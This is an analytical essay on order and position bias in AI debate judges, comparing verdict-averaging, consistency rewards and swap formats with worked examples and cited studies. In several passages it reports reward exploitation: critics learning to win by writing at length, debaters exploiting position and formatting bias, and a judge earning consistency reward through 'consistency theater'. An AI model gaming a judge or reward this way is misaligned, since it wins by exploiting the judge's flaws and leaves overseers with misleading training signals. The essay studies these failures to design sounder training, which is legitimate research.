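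The judge's log-odds are now 3.0 in one order and −1.0 in the other. Averaging the verdicts gives 0.611, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.731. Without the position bonus, this judge would favour the ban with a probability of 0.818 after reading the warning first and 0.622 after reading it second, so there is no single order-free win rate for either method to recover. The special argument can't be detected from the verdicts either, because a merit of 1.0 and a position bonus of 2.0 would produce the same two win rates without it.

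The example also raises doubts about whether a judge would endorse the average on reflection. A mean of 0.575 is the chance that the case for the ban wins when someone reads the debate in a random order, and it need not match any judge's opinion. A judge shown their two conflicting verdicts might accept the average as fair to both debaters. They might also decide that they understood the debate better when they read the warning before the figures, and that their verdict from that reading should count for more, but an equal average gives both verdicts the same weight.

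Equal weights are a natural choice for two orders because each side gets each position once. Frames have no comparable starting point, so the economic methods for choices that depend on framing become relevant later.

### How much noise the coin toss adds

In the car-ban example, a single verdict in a random order has a variance of 0.244. Averaging two verdicts, with a separate coin toss to choose the order for each, halves the variance to 0.122. Averaging one verdict from each order also takes two readings, but reduces the variance to 0.075.

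The judge's inconsistency within each order contributes 0.151 to the variance of a single verdict, and the difference between the orders contributes 0.094. The total is slightly lower than their sum because of rounding. If the judge reads a debate twice, with each order chosen independently at random, both readings may use the same order, so some of the between-order variance remains. Reading the debate once in each order removes that variance and halves the within-order variance. A trainer using random orders would need slightly more than three readings of the same debate to match this precision.

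Eight votes in one fixed order, as in the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, give a poor estimate of the order-averaged target. If the case for the ban always came first, the mean of the eight votes would have a variance of only 0.013, but it would be centred on 0.881 instead of 0.575. Its average squared error would be 0.107, compared with 0.075 for two readings in opposite orders. Where a format allows the judge to read the sides in either order, splitting the eight votes into four and four would require no extra votes.

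How much balancing helps depends heavily on the size of the position bonus. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the first speaker won 61% of verdicts, which would imply a bonus of about 0.45 if the sides were otherwise evenly matched. Differences between the stories make the true figure uncertain. With a bonus that small, one verdict in each order is barely less noisy than two verdicts in random orders (0.113 against 0.118 in the table).

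*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found something similar when it varied the order of the possible scores on a rubric from which AI judges chose. It compared the average of ten readings in balanced orders with the average of ten readings in random orders. In 10 of 12 comparisons, there was no clear difference in how well the averages correlated with human scores. Changing the order improved agreement with people only if the judge was strongly biased to begin with. These results match what the variance calculation predicts, but they are indirect evidence about the order of arguments because the experiment varied only the order of scores.

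Some debate judges have a strong order bias. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was 94.8% in one order and 29.3% in the other, so debate appeared to help or harm this judge depending on the order. The gap of more than 65 points is larger than the 61 points in the car-ban example, so a real judge can be as biased as the invented one.

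The Gemma result qualifies the advice from 2024. Randomizing the order for each debate would still give an unbiased estimate of the model's average accuracy, about 62%. But someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the judge was mediocre, when its verdicts depended mainly on the order. Deciding whether a judge is fit for the job therefore also requires recording the orders and comparing the results for each.

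### A second reading or a new debate

A trainer with a limited number of readings can either judge some debates in both orders or judge twice as many debates in one random order each. The better choice depends on how much the questions differ from one another.

Suppose the trainer is limited to *N* readings and wants to estimate the average reward over many questions. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the order-averaged win rate across questions, *w* the average variance of a verdict within one order, and *d* half the gap between a question's two win rates. For simplicity, assume *w* and *d* are the same for every question.

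- With one random order on each of *N* questions, the variance of the estimate is (*s*² + *w* + *d*²)/*N*.
- With both orders on each of *N*/2 questions, the variance is (2*s*² + *w*)/*N*.

Reading the same debate in both orders is better than judging a new question when *d*, half the order gap, is greater than *s*, the typical difference between questions. In the car-ban example, *d* is about 31 percentage points. If the trainer's other questions are also closely contested, with order-averaged win rates mostly between 40% and 70%, *s* will be much smaller than that, and the trainer should use both orders. If the order gap is only 10 points, a new question will usually be more informative.

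The same calculation may explain why Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders reduced variance only slightly. Their questions had correct answers, and a judge is likely to get some of them right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. Most of the variation then comes from differences between questions, which a second reading of the same question can't reduce. On closely contested value questions, more of the variation comes from the judge and the order, so using both orders could reduce variance considerably more.

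A new question also needs a new debate, and the formulas above leave out the work of generating it. If that takes as much work as one reading, then for a judge like the one in the car-ban example, judging the same debate in both orders is better than adding a new question, however much the questions differ. Generating a debate can take much more work than that. For their main results, Khan and colleagues had each debater draft 16 versions of every speech and keep the most persuasive, or 96 drafts for a three-round debate. A second reading by an AI judge adds little to that. With human judges, the reading is likely to take more work than generating the debate, which strengthens the case for new questions.

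The precision formulas don't account for the possibility that training on more questions may help debaters cope with unfamiliar ones. But if the trainer needs a dependable verdict on the car ban itself, readings of other debates don't help.

### What human verdicts would cost

Reading a debate in every possible order quickly becomes infeasible as the number of arguments grows. A debate with *k* separate arguments has *k*! orders, or *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1, so six arguments have 720 orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

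Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, which gives a realistic price for human verdicts. The calculations here leave out recruitment fees and use $4.50 per verdict, because value questions offer no basis for the bonus. One verdict for each of the 720 orders of six arguments would cost $3,240 per debate.

Sampling avoids this growth. If 100 different people each read the arguments in a random order, at a total cost of $450, the standard error of their mean verdict is at most five percentage points, whether there are two possible orders or 3.6 million. With a few readings, a trainer can also partly balance the orders, for instance by rotating a list of six arguments so that each appears once in every position, which takes six orders instead of 720. But rotation keeps most neighbouring arguments together, so it won't average out the effect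 if one argument makes the next more convincing.

Measuring the effect of order on a particular question costs much more than estimating an average reward. Suppose a researcher wants to know the gap between the two win rates to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, and has *n* people read the debate in each order. In the worst case, when both win rates are close to 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5/*n*). A margin of 0.10 therefore requires about 192 people per order, or 384 in all, which costs $1,728 for one question at $4.50 per person.

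Some verdicts will be unusable. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading implausibly fast. At that exclusion rate, the researcher would need to recruit about 417 people, which raises the cost to $1,877 if excluded participants are also paid. Halving the margin of error to five points would require four times as many people.

Spreading the same 384 readings over 192 questions, with one reading in each order, would measure the average order gap about as precisely. It would show whether judges generally favour the side that comes first, which may be enough for choosing a format. But it would not show which questions have large gaps, and gaps in opposite directions would cancel in the average. Auditing 100 questions individually to within 10 points would cost $172,800 before exclusions, whereas collecting one verdict per question, with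 the order chosen at random, would cost $450.

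## Rewarding only verdicts that survive a swap: the J1 judge

When a judge gives opposite verdicts on a debate read in two orders, the order-averaged target gives each side a reward of one half. A trainer could instead conclude that the judge has no settled verdict, and reward only verdicts that are the same in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule in *J1*, where they trained language models to judge which of two responses was better. In one version, they rewarded the model only if it picked correctly in both orders.

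That reward depends on knowing which response is better. Nobody knows this for value questions, so a trainer who copies the method can check only whether the two verdicts agree, and a judge can pick the same response in both orders without weighing any arguments.

### How J1 learned to judge

The researchers, who work at Meta, needed pairs of responses in which they knew which one was better. They started from 22,000 prompts, made up of 5,000 mathematics problems and 17,000 requests that people had typed to a chatbot. For the mathematics problems, the worse response was one that reached the wrong answer. The users' requests had no answer key, so the researchers had a language model alter each request and answer the altered version. They used that answer as the worse response, because it should fit the original request less well than a response written for it.

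The judge reads the request and both responses, writes its reasoning and names the better response. During training it makes five attempts at each comparison, and attempts that earn more than the group's average become more likely. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. Each pair appears in both orders within the same batch, so a judge that always picks the first response earns half the available reward. With the consistency reward, the judge earns 1 only if it is correct in both orders, so always picking the first response earns nothing.

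Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that reads only one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It earns a reward if the better response gets the higher score. The order of the responses cannot affect this judge, but the judge can give both the same score.

The table shows results for the smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers, and JudgeBench contains 350 harder pairs. For judges that compare two responses, a "conflict" is a verdict that changes when the responses are swapped, and for the judge that scores each response separately, it is a tie.

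| Judge | PPE Correctness: right in both orders | PPE Correctness: conflicts | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Trained on one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Trained with the consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
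| Trained to score responses alone | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On PPE Correctness, adding the consistency reward cut the flip rate by about eight percentage points, but accuracy in a typical single reading stayed between 58% and 59%. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by nearly five points. The share that it neither got right twice nor flipped on also rose, from about 24% to 27%, so part of the gain in consistency came from the judge making the same mistake in both orders. On JudgeBench, that share fell slightly, but the judge's accuracy still differed by about 12 points between the two orders, as it had without the consistency reward, though in the opposite direction.

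The judge that scores each response separately looks much better than the others, but the measure gives no credit when swapping the responses changes the verdict. If a tie or a changed verdict counts as half a point, as it does under order-averaging, this judge and the one trained with the consistency reward both score about 58% on PPE Correctness. On JudgeBench, the judge that scores responses separately still leads by about three points.

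Scoring each response on its own also did badly on a set of human preferences, the closest of these tests to value questions. The larger, 70-billion-parameter model matched people's choices 66.3% of the time when it compared responses and 50.6% when it gave each a single score. Averaging 32 scores per response raised the second figure to 65.1%, so much of the shortfall probably came from ties and noisy scores. Debate speeches also often answer the other side, and a judge who reads only one speech can't tell whether it does so fairly.

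J1 is limited evidence for the consistency reward. Whitehouse and colleagues report results with that reward only for the smaller model, and their headline results match those of the version trained on both orders without it.

### Other judges trained to ignore order

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) links the two orders in another way. Its judge makes 32 attempts at each comparison, 16 with the responses in each order. The reward for an attempt still depends only on whether that verdict is correct, but training compares that reward with both the average for the same order and the average across both orders.

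On JudgeBench, this raised the share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders from 49.1% to 56.9%, and the share on which its verdicts agreed from 68.9% to 81.1%. Including each pair in both orders as two training examples took twice as long and helped less, reaching 51.7% and 77.7%. When the researchers used only the average across both orders, the judge barely improved.

The judge was trained on mathematics and logical reading problems. Its scores fell on two tests with less clear-cut answers, by 5.4 points on a test of helpfulness and safety and by 2.3 points on a test of long answers to open questions. A second judge that started from a weaker model improved on both. The narrow training material may explain the losses, but they show that a judge can become more stable on reasoning problems without getting better at judging questions closer to values.

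*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) trains a judge of text and images with separate rewards for correctness and consistency. The judge can therefore earn the consistency reward for a verdict that is wrong in both orders. To test consistency, the researchers swap the two responses and every reference to them in the judge's notes, then have the judge regenerate only its evaluation and scores. This is an easier test than a fresh reading, because the notes may reflect the original order.

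Before this training, the judge chose the first response about twice as often as the second. Afterwards, it chose each nearly equally often. The judge also scored 77.0% on a benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score between 70% and 76%, though this comparison doesn't show how much the consistency reward contributed. Kumar and colleagues concede that a model could earn that reward through "consistency theater", by producing descriptions that fit together but have nothing to do with the images. In a test on the untrained model, verdicts were more consistent when the images were blank than when they came from a different example, even though blank images contain no evidence.

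Consistency can also cover more than order. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewards a judge when the scores it gives to responses one at a time agree with its direct comparison of them. The two methods agreed in 65.5% of cases, up from 60.6% before training. An earlier training stage uses examples of biased and unbiased judgments to address bias from order, length and formatting. The researchers had to decide in advance that each of these features should not matter.

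### What remains without a right answer

J1's consistency reward requires the two verdicts to agree and to pick the response that the researchers know to be better. In the car-ban debate, neither side is known to be better, so only the agreement condition remains, and many rules satisfy it perfectly. A judge that always picks the longer speech, or the one with more commas, gives the same verdict in both orders. If agreement were the whole reward, training would not favor a judge that weighs arguments over one that follows either of these rules. If debaters were trained on the verdicts of a judge that picks the longer speech, they would learn to write more.

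Meta's method for users' requests only partly solves this problem. A trainer could pair a good speech about the car ban with one that answers a slightly different question, and reward the judge for preferring the first. That would teach the judge to reject irrelevant speeches, but it would not provide a label for a pair in which both speeches are relevant and competent.

The usual way of measuring order effects has the same limitation. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) measures most biases by how often the judge still picks the correct output, but measures position bias only by how often the verdict stays the same when the outputs are swapped. A judge that always picked the longer output would get a perfect score on position bias.

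Such judges are common. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies for reducing bias in five language models. Each bias score is the share of cases in which the judge preferred one kind of response minus the share in which it preferred the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means a complete preference. Position bias was at most 0.04. Style bias, measured with two responses that had the same content but different formatting, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges mostly preferred markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose.

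People showed this preference less strongly. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Some models also favoured padded responses. Llama 3.3 had a length bias of 0.44, but Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter responses.

Style bias changed by no more than 0.06 when responses were compared in both orders and conflicting verdicts were recorded as ties. A judge that prefers headings prefers them in either position, so its verdicts agree and no tie is recorded. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more, cutting Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.49.

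The figure of 0.04 is weaker evidence that order has little effect than it seems, because Soumik measured position bias by showing judges two identical responses and allowing them to declare a tie. A judge can pass this test by noticing that the responses are the same, and might still follow order when two different responses are close in quality. With the swap, Claude's final result was a tie in 32.8% of ordinary comparisons. Some of these may have been ties in both orders, but a prompt that also asked for reasoning and scores on several criteria reduced the share to 12.5%, and Soumik attributes the drop to fewer conflicts between orders.

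A trainer can also try to teach the judge which criteria to use. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, argue that verdicts on subjective tasks depend heavily on which criteria a judge picks and how it weighs them, and that rewarding only the final verdict gives little guidance on either. They trained judges on the short explanations people had written for their preferences. These judges scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher on subjective categories than judges rewarded only for correct verdicts. Training on explanations would help to rule out a judge that looks only at length, since few people would give length as their reason. But the method still uses human preferences as the standard, and people disagree about the car ban in both their preferences and their reasons.

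### The stable-verdict target for debaters

All these methods train the judge. To train debaters instead, a trainer can leave the judge unchanged and apply the stability test to its verdicts. Under the stable-verdict target, a side earns +1 if it wins in every order tested and −1 if it loses in every order. If the verdicts conflict, the trainer either gives both sides 0 or discards the debate.

Giving 0 for conflicts adds nothing new when there are two orders and one reading of each. Score each verdict as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

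| Verdicts in the two orders | Average score | Stable-verdict target |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | +1 | +1 |
| Win, loss | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, win | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, loss | −1 | −1 |

The two targets are identical in every case, so this version is no more cautious than averaging, even though it sounds it. Like averaging, it shrinks towards an even split as the judge becomes more sensitive to order.

Copying J1's rule literally would make the debate no longer zero-sum. J1 gets a reward of 0 both for conflicting verdicts and for two wrong ones, so the equivalent rule would give a debater 1 for winning in both orders and 0 otherwise. Neither debater would get anything when the verdicts conflict, so both could gain by making the outcome predictable, for instance if one of them reliably conceded.

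The stable-verdict target differs from the average once the trainer takes more readings. Suppose the judge reads the car-ban debate twice in each order, and a side must win all four times to earn +1. If mixed verdicts earn 0, the expected reward for the side in favour falls from 0.15 to about 0.05, while the average remains at 0.15.

Discarding debates with conflicting verdicts can also change the results. In the simple training update described earlier, which multiplies the reward by a gradient, a discarded debate contributes nothing, just like a debate with a reward of 0. The results differ if the trainer has the judge reread each debate until its verdicts agree, or keeps only the agreed verdicts as labels for training another model. In both cases, the surviving verdicts take the place of the discarded ones.

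### What discarding does to the car-ban debate

In the car-ban debate, the side in favour wins 88% of readings in first position and 27% in second. If readings are independent, it wins in both orders with probability 0.881 × 0.269, or about 24%, and the opponents do so with probability 0.119 × 0.731, or about 9%. The verdicts then agree in 32% of pairs, and the side in favour wins 73% of those. Each kept verdict takes about 6.2 readings, because the trainer needs two readings per pair and keeps about one pair in three.

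With two readings in each order, all four verdicts agree in only 6.4% of cases. The favoured side's share rises to 88%, and each kept verdict takes about 63 readings. At the earlier price of $4.50 per human verdict, that costs about $283, compared with $28 for the two-reading version. If each person saw only one order, the agreement would also be between different people, which the economic methods discussed later address.

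These numbers follow from the log-odds model of the judge, in which a side has merit *m* and gains a bonus *b* in one position and loses it in the other. The odds that the side wins twice rather than loses twice are

*p*₁*p*₂ / [(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)] = e^(*m* + *b*) × e^(*m* − *b*) = e^(2*m*).

The position bonus cancels. This is a real advantage over averaging verdicts, as the following table shows for a merit of 0.5.

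| Position bonus | Pairs of verdicts that agree | Favoured side's share of agreed verdicts | Favoured side's share when averaging | Readings per kept verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 73% | 62% | 3.8 |
| 0.45 | 51% | 73% | 62% | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 73% | 58% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 4% | 73% | 51% | 50 |

It also removes the weaker side's incentive to make the judge more sensitive to order. If the trainer rereads until the verdicts agree, that side's share stays at 27% however large the bonus becomes, although training takes more compute.

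But the filter also doubles the merit. A judge with a merit of 0.5 and no position bonus would favour the ban 62% of the time, and the filter raises this to 73%. Two readings in each order multiply the merit by four, which gives 88%. The speeches and the judge are unchanged, so the increase comes from the stricter filter. A trainer who keeps many verdicts on the same debate can correct for this by halving the log-odds of the 73% to recover the 62%. Without that correction, the debaters learn from a judge that seems more decided than it is.

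The filter also doubles any other influence on the judge's log-odds that is the same in both positions. Suppose the opponents of the ban add headings and bullet points, and this raises their log-odds by 1.0 wherever their speech appears. Under averaging, their share of the verdicts rises from 42.5% to 57.5%. Under the filter, it rises from 27% to 73%, a gain about three times as large in percentage points. So although the filter removes the position bonus, it gives debaters a stronger reason to exploit the style bias that Soumik found.

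For the order effect to cancel, the bonus must also be equally large in both positions. If an argument works only when the judge reads it first, like the warning about roadworks in the previous section, some of the order effect remains in the kept verdicts.

The readings also need to be independent. If a model always gives the same verdict for the same text, and its verdicts conflict when the order of the debate is swapped, they will still conflict however often it rereads the debate. Extra readings then cost money without making the filter stricter, and the trainer can only discard the debate.

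### Which questions the filter removes

Agreement between two verdicts is weaker evidence of a settled view than it sounds. A judge who tossed a coin for every verdict would agree with itself half the time, even though all its verdicts would be noise. It would pass the two-reading filter more often than the judge in the car-ban debate, and the four-reading filter about twice as often (12.5% against 6.4%).

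Xu and colleagues found that verdicts flipped more often on harder tasks, and they take this as a sign that the judges were guessing. If so, some of the consistent verdicts are guesses too. A judge that guessed at random on 62% of pairs and was stable on the rest would be consistent on 69% of them, about as often as their judge was before training.

The filter also changes which questions the debaters learn from. On a one-sided question, the same judge might favour one side 95% of the time without its position bonus. With the bonus of 1.5, its two verdicts would agree in 80% of pairs, compared with 32% for the car ban. If the trainer starts with equal numbers of both kinds of question and reads each debate once per order, contested questions like the car ban make up 29% of the kept verdicts. With two readings per order, they make up 9%. Most of the training therefore goes to questions on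 which the judge needed the least help, although debate is meant to help with the hard ones.

A defender of the filter can reply that abstaining on contested questions may be right. If a judge supports the ban after one reading and opposes it after another, neither verdict seems worth training on. Many judges would probably agree if shown the conflict. The debaters could still learn to argue well by training on clearer questions, and those skills might carry over to contested ones.

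Soumik's results support this reply in some settings and count against it in others. On ordinary chatbot responses, where human labels include ties, recording conflicting verdicts as ties raised agreement with those labels for all five models, by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, though most of these gains were too small to distinguish from chance. On a benchmark where one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing, the same rule lowered agreement for all five models, by up to 11 points, because it replaced correct verdicts with ties. Abstaining helps when "neither" is a reasonable answer, as it sometimes is on value questions.

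Conflict between orders does not identify those cases. The car-ban judge leans modestly towards the ban, but a large position bonus hides the lean, and its verdicts conflict 68% of the time. A judge with no lean and no bonus would conflict 50% of the time, so the filter would keep more verdicts from the judge with no view than from the one with a view. To abstain for the right reason, the trainer would need enough readings in each order to distinguish an even split from a lean hidden by the position bonus, or would have to ask the judge directly.

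If training discards the debate, people will still ask the system about the car ban, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

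## Simultaneous speeches and fixed roles: what can be swapped in a real debate

Both averaging verdicts and keeping only stable ones require a judge to read the same debate in two orders. This is easy if each side writes one speech without seeing the other's. But in most debates the sides answer each other, and a reply makes sense only after the speech it replies to.

Suppose the supporters of the car ban say that shops gained trade when a nearby city closed its centre to cars, and the opponents reply that most of those shops sell to tourists. If a researcher puts the opponents' speech first in every round, the judge reads this reply before the claim it answers. In the next round, the supporters seem to ignore the speech just before theirs, because they hadn't seen it when they wrote. If the verdict changes, the judge may be reacting to the order or to speeches that no longer fit together.

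Which swap makes sense therefore depends on the format:

| Format | What the debaters can answer | Swap that keeps the debate coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating turns | The second speaker can answer every speech, the first speaker all but the last | Rerun swap |
| Simultaneous rounds | Both sides can answer speeches from earlier rounds | Replay swap within each round |
| Proposer and critic | The critic answers the proposal | Rerun swap, with the other answer as the proposal |

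### Does the second speaker have an advantage?

In an alternating debate with three speeches per side, the second speaker has the last word and can answer three speeches, while the first speaker can answer only two. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used both alternating and simultaneous debates on 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. The alternating debates could not be reordered, so the paper used a rerun swap, which it calls a "pseudo-swap". The second speaker's lead was statistically significant in five of the six model pairings.

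This result is weaker evidence about order than it seems, because the opener also chose which side to defend. Before choosing, it read a description of a judge whose opinions clashed with its own, and it often switched to that judge's side. But the researchers told the actual judge, another language model, to be objective and gave it no such opinions. The opener may therefore have often picked the side that the actual judge found less convincing. Changing who opens doesn't solve this problem, because if both models pick the same side when they open, that side speaks first in both debates.

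The effect could be large, because on average the judge chose the same side in 86% of a question's alternating debates, whichever models were arguing. If openers took the side the judge disliked 60% of the time, second speakers would win about 57% of debates even if order made no difference. Over the 290 debates in each pairing, that would be statistically significant. An extra reply and the last word are still good reasons to expect an advantage, but these debates can't show how big it is.

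### Writing at the same time, reading in order

The 2025 result led Carro and colleagues to avoid alternating turns in their 2026 study, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated by writing simultaneously, each producing three speeches of up to 100 words. The questions were factual, which let the researchers measure accuracy, but covered subjects that few people know well. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research into them.

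The researchers asked 92 people to choose between two statements, read one debate and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct answers) to 57.6% (53). In a comparison group of 80 people, who questioned a single AI advocate instead of reading a debate, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%.

The debates seem to have helped, since 19 readers switched to the correct answer and only four switched away from it. Most readers started out wrong, so random changes of mind would also have raised their accuracy, but 23 random changes would have produced about 13.5 corrections and 9.5 new errors on average. The final accuracy was still modest, and its 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 68% includes the 50% expected from guessing.

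Even when debaters write at the same time, the judge has to read one speech first. Carro and colleagues used a replay swap to make two versions of each debate, but they do not report which version each person read or how accuracy differed between the versions. In the detective debates described earlier, the first speaker won 61% of verdicts. A similar bias among people in this study could alone explain an accuracy of 57.6% if most of them read the correct side first, but not if they read the two versions equally often.

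The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows their accuracy when the researchers gave them no prior belief to adopt.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
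| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The judges that started with high accuracy also had little room to improve, probably because they already knew many of the facts.

For the small open models at the bottom of the table, order explains much of the result. Llama's accuracy was 83.3% when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second, so the debates helped it in one order and misled it in the other. Gemma scored 67.7% and 27.3%. (The larger gap reported earlier for Gemma came from a version told to start from the correct general belief.) The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 for order effects only with an assigned belief, and found no significant difference.

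These small judges favoured whichever side came first, whereas the judge of the alternating debates seemed to favour the second speaker. Simultaneous writing removes one side's extra reply, but it doesn't remove the judge's order bias. It does let a trainer use a proper replay swap, along with the averaging and filtering methods already described that depend on it.

Each speech answers only earlier rounds, so a trainer can choose separately in each round which side the judge reads first. Three rounds give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orders in which every reply still follows the speech it answers, compared with the two orders in this study. When panels of AI judges discussed their verdicts, Carro and colleagues similarly reversed the order of the judges' contributions between the first and second rounds, so that each judge had the same average position. In a two-round debate, this would give the order A,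 B, B, A, so the judge would read A both first and last. Tossing a coin for each round avoids consistently giving either side both positions.

### When one side proposes and the other attacks

In some debates, the two sides have different jobs. One debater proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and the judge decides whether to accept the answer. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model learned both jobs, with a different prompt for each, and a smaller model acted as the judge. Adding a critic produced a gain of about two percentage points, which closed a little under half of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers.

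In early runs with no word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle objection.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the same roles without training any debaters. They tested whether a critic helped a weaker judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones in programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposal, so it never had to attack an answer it thought was right. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, and made no clear difference in the other two. The score gives correct and incorrect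 answers equal weight. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

In both studies, the proposal comes before the critique. A replay swap would reverse that order, so the judge would read an attack on an answer it hadn't seen. Exchanging the debaters would change nothing in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, since the same model plays both parts. The useful swap is to change which answer the critic attacks.

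For the car ban, the trainer would hold two debates. In one, the proposer defends the ban and the critic attacks it. In the other, the proposer defends continuing to admit cars and the critic attacks that. Let *a* be the share of votes that accept the ban in the first debate, and *b* the share that accept admitting cars in the second. The ban's votes in the second debate are the rejections, 1 − *b*, so its average reward is

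½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

The reward depends only on the difference between the two acceptance rates. If the judge accepts the ban in six votes out of eight and admitting cars in four out of eight, the ban's reward is 0.625. An advantage that adds the same amount to both rates, such as a judge's general tendency to accept proposals, cancels out.

An extreme imbalance between the roles makes this reward uninformative, as a large position bonus does. If long critiques push the acceptance rates down to 5% for the ban and 2% for admitting cars, the reward for the ban is 0.515. The two sides then get almost the same reward whatever the merits of their cases, while the critic in each debate still gets a high reward for writing at length. A trainer therefore needs something like a word limit as well as the swap.

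The swap also requires a judge to compare the two options. A judge who is asked each time whether the proposal is good enough can consistently reject both the ban and the present arrangement, perhaps because they prefer a charge for driving into the centre. The trainer should instead ask which of the two policies is better, and have the critic argue for the alternative as well as against the proposal. This makes the format less like checking a mathematics solution, where the critic need not offer another answer.

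On reflection, a judge might also object to treating the two options alike. Many people think that those who want to change a policy should carry the burden of proof. A judge who agrees would expect the ban to face a stricter test than the present arrangement, and might not accept a target designed to remove that difference. The judge could include the burden of proof in the comparison, for example by supporting the ban only if it is clearly better. That would keep the presumption against change, but the verdict would not depend on which option was presented as the proposal.

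### What debaters learn under each swap

A swap changes the rewards, and over many debates this changes how debaters argue. The following argument about those incentives is a prediction, not an experimental result.

Suppose the side in favour of the ban can write three kinds of speech. These invented win rates assume that the opponents' speeches stay the same:

| Kind of speech | Win rate when first | Win rate when second | Average |
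|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a self-contained case | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Sets the terms of the question early | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Saves a surprising claim for the end | 35% | 70% | 52.5% |

If a trainer uses a replay swap and chooses the position at random after the debater has finished writing, the debater does best by writing a self-contained case, because a speech that exploits one position loses more in the other than it gains.

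In a rerun swap, the debater usually knows whether it is going first. It can set the terms of the question when it opens and save a surprising claim for when it closes, which gives it an average win rate of 67.5%. Its opponent can learn to do the same. If the second speaker then wins 60% of debates whichever side it is on, the swap makes each side win half the time on average, but both debaters have still learned to exploit the advantage of speaking second.

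Averaging the rewards from the two debates doesn't change this. Let *S*₁ be the speeches a debater writes when it goes first and *V*₁ the verdict on that debate. Let *V*₂ be the verdict on the separate debate in which it goes second. With the simple training update described earlier, giving both debates the average reward produces this update for *S*₁:

½*V*₁ × ∇log π(*S*₁) + ½*V*₂ × ∇log π(*S*₁).

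The second term averages to zero, because *V*₂ comes from a separate debate and doesn't depend on the speeches in *S*₁. The first term is half the update the debater would get from the verdict on *S*₁ alone. The debater therefore still learns to write speeches that win when it goes first, but in smaller steps, and *V*₂ only adds noise. In a replay swap, both verdicts depend on the same speeches, so both affect what the debater learns about them.

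A rerun swap is still useful for deciding which answer to reward. If supporters of the ban always spoke second, the system might learn to recommend the ban because its supporters had the last word. Having each side speak second in half the debates prevents this, but debaters can still learn different tactics for speaking first and speaking second.

The early runs by Kenton and colleagues give some indirect support for this prediction. The critic knew its role and learned to win by writing at length. A trainer can't hide that role, because a critic has to know what it is criticising.

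Simultaneous debates can hide the judge's reading order from the debaters, but the debaters can still work it out in some cases. They read the transcript of earlier rounds before writing their next speeches, and it may show the sides in the order the judge will see. Their names also reveal the order if the judge always reads "Debater 1" first. Giving the debaters neutral names and choosing the judge's order only after the last speech avoids both problems.

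### What simultaneous speeches lose

The main drawback of simultaneous speeches is fewer direct replies. In a three-round simultaneous debate, both final speeches go unanswered, whereas only one does in an alternating debate. Both sides can save a doubtful claim for the end, which is fair to the debaters but leaves the judge with two sets of unchallenged claims. Debaters also have fewer chances to follow up on questions. If the opponents ask in the second round how shops will receive deliveries, the supporters can answer in the third, but the opponents can't respond if the answer is evasive.

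The evidence on how much these replies matter is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that removing all the later speeches made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, since almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first response. But their judges could check a critic's claim against a program or a puzzle. A claim about what a city owes its shopkeepers is harder to check, so an opponent's reply may matter more. Elasky and colleagues also did not test the value of rebuttals in training. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it faster, and adding another round of debate made up for this.

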